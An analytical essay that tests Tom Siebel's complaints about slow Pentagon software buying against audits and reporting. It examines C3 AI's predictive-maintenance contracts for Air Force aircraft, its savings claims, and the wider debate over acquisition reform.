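Siebel says the Pentagon buys software too slowly and relies too much on huge projects run by large defense contractors, while China invests heavily in AI. Federal officials who buy AI agree with him about the delays. The savings that he and the Pentagon have attributed to C3 AI's software are much less certain. Auditors have also found problems with aircraft maintenance, such as missing spare parts, that faster software purchases would not fix.

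### What he has said

Siebel made his most detailed criticism in a February 2019 interview with C4ISRNET, a defense technology news site. C3 AI had just delivered a working system to the Air Force in six months. Siebel said there was "zero chance" that the Air Force could even issue a request for proposals, the document that invites companies to bid, in that time. He added that the whole project cost a fraction of what officials spend drafting such requests and evaluating bids.

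He also objected to running projects through Lockheed Martin and letting contractors "line up at the trough for these multibillion-dollar multiyear projects". He wanted the military to try many small experiments and expand the ones that worked. His complaint about the size of projects and who gets them overlaps with the argument that the Pentagon pays contractors to build software it could buy, but he did not make that argument explicitly in the interview. He came closer in 2022, when he discussed "the importance of leveraging commercial technology for rapid adoption", though that wording comes from C3 AI's summary of the *Defense & Aerospace Daily Podcast* (2022).

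Siebel has constantly invoked China. In 2019 he described it as a totalitarian state that was making "massive, massive investments" and could put a hundred teams on a problem. "Make no mistake, we're at war with China in artificial intelligence," he told Fortune (2020), urging the incoming Biden administration to commit more resources to military and intelligence AI. His proposed remedy had shifted somewhat, from changing how the Pentagon buys to spending more.

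Siebel later became more worried about what the government might do with AI. In 2019 he said he had never met anyone at the Pentagon who wanted to discuss a system without a human in the loop. In an interview with Runtime, a technology news site, apparently in 2024, he said C3 AI had turned down two government requests, one for software to decide promotions and assignments in a military service and one for help identifying "extremists" in the US population. He still said the country did not want to lose an AI war with China.

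### The 90-day contract

Siebel's main example is C3 AI's first Pentagon contract, which came through the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU). Defense Secretary Ash Carter set up DIU in Silicon Valley in 2015 to bring commercial technology into the military. According to C4ISRNET's profile, DIU contacted Siebel that year and had him under contract ninety days later.

The profile probably gives the wrong year for DIU's first contact with the company. C3 AI (2017) announced the contract on November 1, 2017. That week its president, Ed Abbo, also said that it took ninety days to get from first contact to contract, according to AIwire's *DoD Picks C3 IoT's Predictive Platform for U.S. Air Force* (2017). If Abbo was right, DIU first approached the company in the summer of 2017. The profile may have given the date of DIU's founding instead.

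DIU seems to have compared suppliers rather than skipping that step to save time. C3 AI described a "rigorous evaluation process", and Abbo said the Pentagon had "cast a wide net", although neither named a rival. Abbo thought C3 AI won because it could forecast failures, while other vendors could only monitor a part's current condition, and because it needed only five to ten people, while a typical services project needed 50 to 100.

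The first project covered the E-3 Sentry, a radar aircraft. The Air Force had roughly 40 of them. C3 AI had no sensor data from the aircraft, only maintenance logs, pilots' notes and records such as oil inspections. Its software extracted terms from the text and looked for those that tended to precede a failure. Siebel said "low pressure" could be a warning, for example, while "pressure" alone meant little. C3 AI then trained a model, built the application and taught people to use it, all in six months and for what Siebel called "a couple million bucks". A similar project for the C-5 transport also took six months.

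This case supports Siebel's view that the standard process is too slow for a small software trial. But a Pentagon office bought the software quickly under existing rules, so the case is weak evidence that those rules prevented fast buying. Siebel called the project "a testament to DIU".

Wide use took much longer. In late 2018, C3 AI made an unsolicited proposal to put the entire Air Force fleet on its system. DIU had awarded a follow-on contract by January 2020, according to BigDATAwire's *DoD Looks to Scale Predictive Maintenance* (2020). Yet in December 2022, five years after the first contract, the Air Force was still applying predictive maintenance to only a small number of components on each type of aircraft. That finding comes from *Military Readiness* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress.

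### What the 28% measured

In its profile, C4ISRNET credits C3 AI with reducing unscheduled maintenance on the E-3 by as much as 28%, citing a DIU fact sheet. DIU apparently made a weaker claim in its annual report for 2018. According to C4ISRNET's *Could these 5 projects transform defense* (2019), DIU's analysts found that they could *predict* 28% of unscheduled maintenance on the E-3, across six subsystems, and 32% on the C-5, across ten.

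Predicting a failure helps prevent it only if mechanics have the time and parts to act on the warning. Suppose the six subsystems need 100 unplanned repairs a year and the software predicts 28 of them. If mechanics can act on half of those warnings, unplanned repairs to the six subsystems fall by 14%. If those subsystems account for 40% of the aircraft's unplanned repairs, the total for the aircraft falls by less than 6%.

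The 28% also means little without a false-alarm rate, which neither article gives. Software that flagged every part every day would catch every failure. The figure may be right, but it is not the result of an independent test, because it came from DIU, which had arranged the project and whose value some members of Congress had questioned.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) has since published a higher figure. *C3.ai, Inc. — Predictive Maintenance*, a page in its product catalog, reports that the software reduced unscheduled maintenance on high-priority Air Force subsystems by 40% and severe in-flight malfunctions in the Army by 24%. DIU presents these as observed results, which would be better evidence than a forecast, but it gives no baseline, time period or method.

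Siebel's figures for aircraft availability are harder to believe. In 2019 he said the Air Force secretary's staff had estimated a possible increase of 40%, which C4ISRNET could not confirm. The profile says about 30% of Air Force aircraft could not deploy on a given day. If the other 70% were available, a 40% increase would bring availability to 98%, leaving almost no aircraft in the hangar for inspections or overhauls. In the later Runtime interview he gave a figure of 25%, which would bring availability to 87.5% on the same assumption. He said a C3 AI system could already achieve this, but in 2025 C3 AI claimed only that PANDA had the "potential" to do so.

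### Where the $15 billion came from

The profile also says DIU estimated that the Pentagon could save $15 billion a year by extending the system to all its aircraft. But DIU's 2018 annual report put the saving at $3 billion to $5 billion a year, according to C4ISRNET's *A new artificial intelligence contract to keep planes flying*.

No calculation behind the $15 billion figure has been found. It could be the low end of DIU's range, $3 billion a year, added up over five years. It could also include the value of having more aircraft available, since Siebel has compared a 40% increase in availability with the price of new F-35 fighters. But the Pentagon saves that money only if it then buys fewer aircraft.

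The lower estimate is more plausible. GAO put the Pentagon's spending on maintaining all its weapon systems, including ships and vehicles, at nearly $90 billion a year. Saving $15 billion would cut that by a sixth, while the savings in DIU's published range would cut it by 3% to 6%.

The Air Force's early results were much smaller. Officials told GAO that predictive maintenance had saved an estimated $5 million in two years on ten B-1 bombers, or $250,000 per aircraft per year. On eight C-5s it had avoided $1.2 million of costs in just under two years, or a little over $75,000 per aircraft per year. Abbo said the Air Force has 5,000 aircraft. If each saved as much as a B-1, the total would be $1.25 billion a year. Fuller use of the software could save more per aircraft, and the Army and Navy would add their own savings. But most aircraft are much cheaper to maintain than a B-1, so reaching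 $15 billion would take a very large improvement on these results.

### Why nobody knows how well it works

In its *Audit of the Department of Defense's Implementation of Predictive Maintenance Strategies* (2022), the Department of Defense Inspector General set out to check whether predictive maintenance had met its cost and availability goals. The auditors dropped that question during planning because the military had not fully implemented predictive maintenance on any weapon system. They counted a system as fully implemented only if mechanics regularly replaced its parts based on forecasts, outside a test or pilot program. The services also lacked a standard way to record that a mechanic had removed a part because of a forecast, which makes it hard to compare forecasts with results.

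GAO found six months later that the Air Force had no specific measure of whether predictive maintenance worked. It also found obstacles that had little to do with buying software. Air Force officials said they had no additional spare parts to support predictive maintenance on the KC-135 tanker, one of the aircraft PANDA monitors. Even an accurate warning that a part will fail is of limited use without a replacement, and the Rapid Sustainment Office, which pays for PANDA, had no authority to increase the supply of spares. Overworked mechanics were also reluctant to replace parts that had not yet failed.

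The Air Force has since put the Rapid Sustainment Office in charge of predictive maintenance and updated its plan. But GAO's recommendations that the Air Force set measurable goals and monitor the results were still open as of January 2026. In May 2026, GAO's Diana Maurer said the share of military equipment ready for its missions had declined (Luckenbaugh 2026). She pointed to maintenance delays, parts shortages and a lack of trained staff. The decline does not show that PANDA failed, since readiness might have fallen further without it.

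### Is the Pentagon too slow?

The best independent support for Siebel comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Officials at all five agencies GAO examined, including the Pentagon, said traditional buying schedules fit AI poorly. Staff on Project Linchpin, which builds the Army's AI infrastructure, said developing a system for five years and then merely maintaining it does not suit AI. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs said a standard contract can take two years to award, by which time the agency is no longer buying anything innovative. The 13 purchases GAO studied in depth were not a representative sample, so its findings can't show how common such delays are.

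The Veterans Affairs leaders partly blamed market research requirements. That is awkward for advocates of commercial software, because the 1994 law that favors commercial products relies on agencies to find them through the same research. An agency that skipped the research might buy faster but overlook a product like C3 AI's.

GAO also found that haste can cause trouble. Its main example was Project Maven, a program that uses AI to find possible targets in imagery. Siebel dismissed Maven in 2019 as "a silly little trivial prototype". To move quickly, the Pentagon initially funded Maven without well-defined requirements. Officials then found they could not hold vendors accountable for the weekly deliveries they needed, so they began adding performance requirements. But Maven's managers also tested several vendors with small contracts before committing to larger ones, which is close to what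 Siebel recommended.

Some of the delay may come from too little guidance rather than too many rules. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Pentagon had issued no department-wide guidance on buying AI and had no timeline for doing so. Military officials told GAO that such guidance would help them.

The following month, witnesses at a House Armed Services Committee hearing made much the same complaint as Siebel, C4ISRNET reported. Haniyeh Mahmoudian of DataRobot, an AI company, said that long procurement delays can leave AI tools obsolete. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, wanted the Pentagon to use its faster buying methods more. Both companies sold AI, so their interest was similar to Siebel's. Wang spent much of his testimony on the Pentagon's poor handling of its data, which faster contracts would not fix. The messy E-3 logs show how much work poorly kept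 data can create for a supplier.

### Building, buying and China

Siebel's distrust of huge projects also has some independent support. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) found that the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programs had wasted billions of dollars since 1990. But fighter jet programs are a poor guide to how maintenance software projects turn out. The Pentagon has moved toward the argument for using commercial technology. In written testimony to Congress in May 2026, its AI chief said the department must "leverage – not compete with – commercial innovation" (Stanley, 2026).

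The Navy's experience shows that an in-house system can also work, though not easily. The Navy developed its own predictive software for destroyers and first tried it on one ship. The crew ignored the warnings, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. After the Navy corrected them and coached the crew, sailors acted on more of the warnings. In 2022, GAO found that the Navy was the only service with specific measures for predictive maintenance. A fair test of building against buying would compare a custom system with a commercial one on the same type of aircraft, and no such comparison has surfaced.

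C3 AI's own plans only partly fit Siebel's criticism. A contract for the entire Air Force fleet would probably have been one of the Pentagon's largest AI deals at the time, not another small experiment. Siebel would presumably answer that C3 AI had already proved itself on the E-3 and C-5. He did want the military to expand the trials that worked. But that defense depends heavily on results nobody has independently checked.

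Wang told the 2023 hearing that China spent 1% to 1.5% of its military budget on AI, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% for the United States. Because the US military budget is much larger, the gap in dollars would be much smaller than the tenfold gap Wang described. Even a large gap would not show that procurement rules caused it, since Congress might have provided less money. The better argument for Siebel's side is that most innovation happens outside the military, whatever the military spends. Testimony published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the share at 90% even if the Pentagon doubled or tripled its research budget, and called better access to commercial technology the most urgent priority (CNAS 2024). This supports changing how the Pentagon buys more than it supports Siebel's 2020 request for more resources.

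Siebel founded C3 AI and has been its chief executive again since May 2026. The company would gain if the Pentagon bought commercial software faster, so his numbers need checking, and some of them hold up badly. But officials with nothing to sell have also complained about delays, so his financial interest doesn't undermine that complaint.

### What looser rules could cost

Critics of acquisition reform worry that the Pentagon will pay too much for products that don't work. *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (Toh and Gledhill, 2025) focuses on certified cost data, which helps officials judge whether a price is fair. Sellers of commercial products don't have to provide this data because competition is supposed to keep their prices down. But a product can count as commercial if it is "of a type" that the public buys, even when no civilian customer wants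 that version. Toh and Gledhill say Honeywell doubled the price of the Chinook helicopter's engine after the government classified it as commercial.

C3 AI's prices are easier to check than those of a company that sells only to the military, because it also has industrial customers. The Air Force could ask what an oil company pays for similar software. That would be only a rough guide, because an oil company does not need forecasts for a bomber, and the prices of large software deals are often confidential.

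Toh and Gledhill also object to production OTAs awarded without full competition. They cite the Army's augmented-reality headset as an example of inadequate testing. The Army awarded Microsoft an OTA worth up to $22 billion in 2018, but four years later program officials still had not defined how satisfied soldiers had to be with the headset. After seven years and $1.5 billion, the Army had yet to choose a working prototype.

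Another risk is that an agency becomes dependent on its supplier. Suppose a rival offers to replace the Air Force's maintenance software for $10 million a year, but moving the data, rebuilding the models and retraining mechanics would cost $30 million. Switching would cost $80 million over five years, so the existing supplier could charge almost $16 million a year and still be cheaper. GAO found a related problem at the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which could not share its AI system's damage assessments with state partners because it had not obtained the necessary data rights.

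Supporters of reform reply that the old rules keep good suppliers away. They argue that requiring certified cost data is unrealistic for software because much of the cost is intangible, although Toh and Gledhill answer that companies track these costs anyway. OTAs also spare companies from setting up special accounting systems for the government. Custom software, too, can leave an agency dependent on the contractor that wrote it if no other contractor can maintain it.

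Agencies can reduce the risk through their contracts. In April 2025 guidance, the White House told them to address lock-in and data rights when buying AI, and encouraged them to test products before committing. They can also refuse to pay too much. The Army rejected proposals to put AI targeting software on a new combat vehicle. The software would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total.

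The two sides disagree partly about which rules cause the delays. Toh and Gledhill say there is little evidence that cost data or testing causes them, and cite a 2022 GAO finding that the vast majority of Pentagon contracts don't require certified cost data. The Veterans Affairs officials who described two-year waits blamed market research and a slow approval process. If the Pentagon's delays have similar causes, it could speed up many purchases by shortening approvals while keeping the cost data and testing that help it judge what it is buying.
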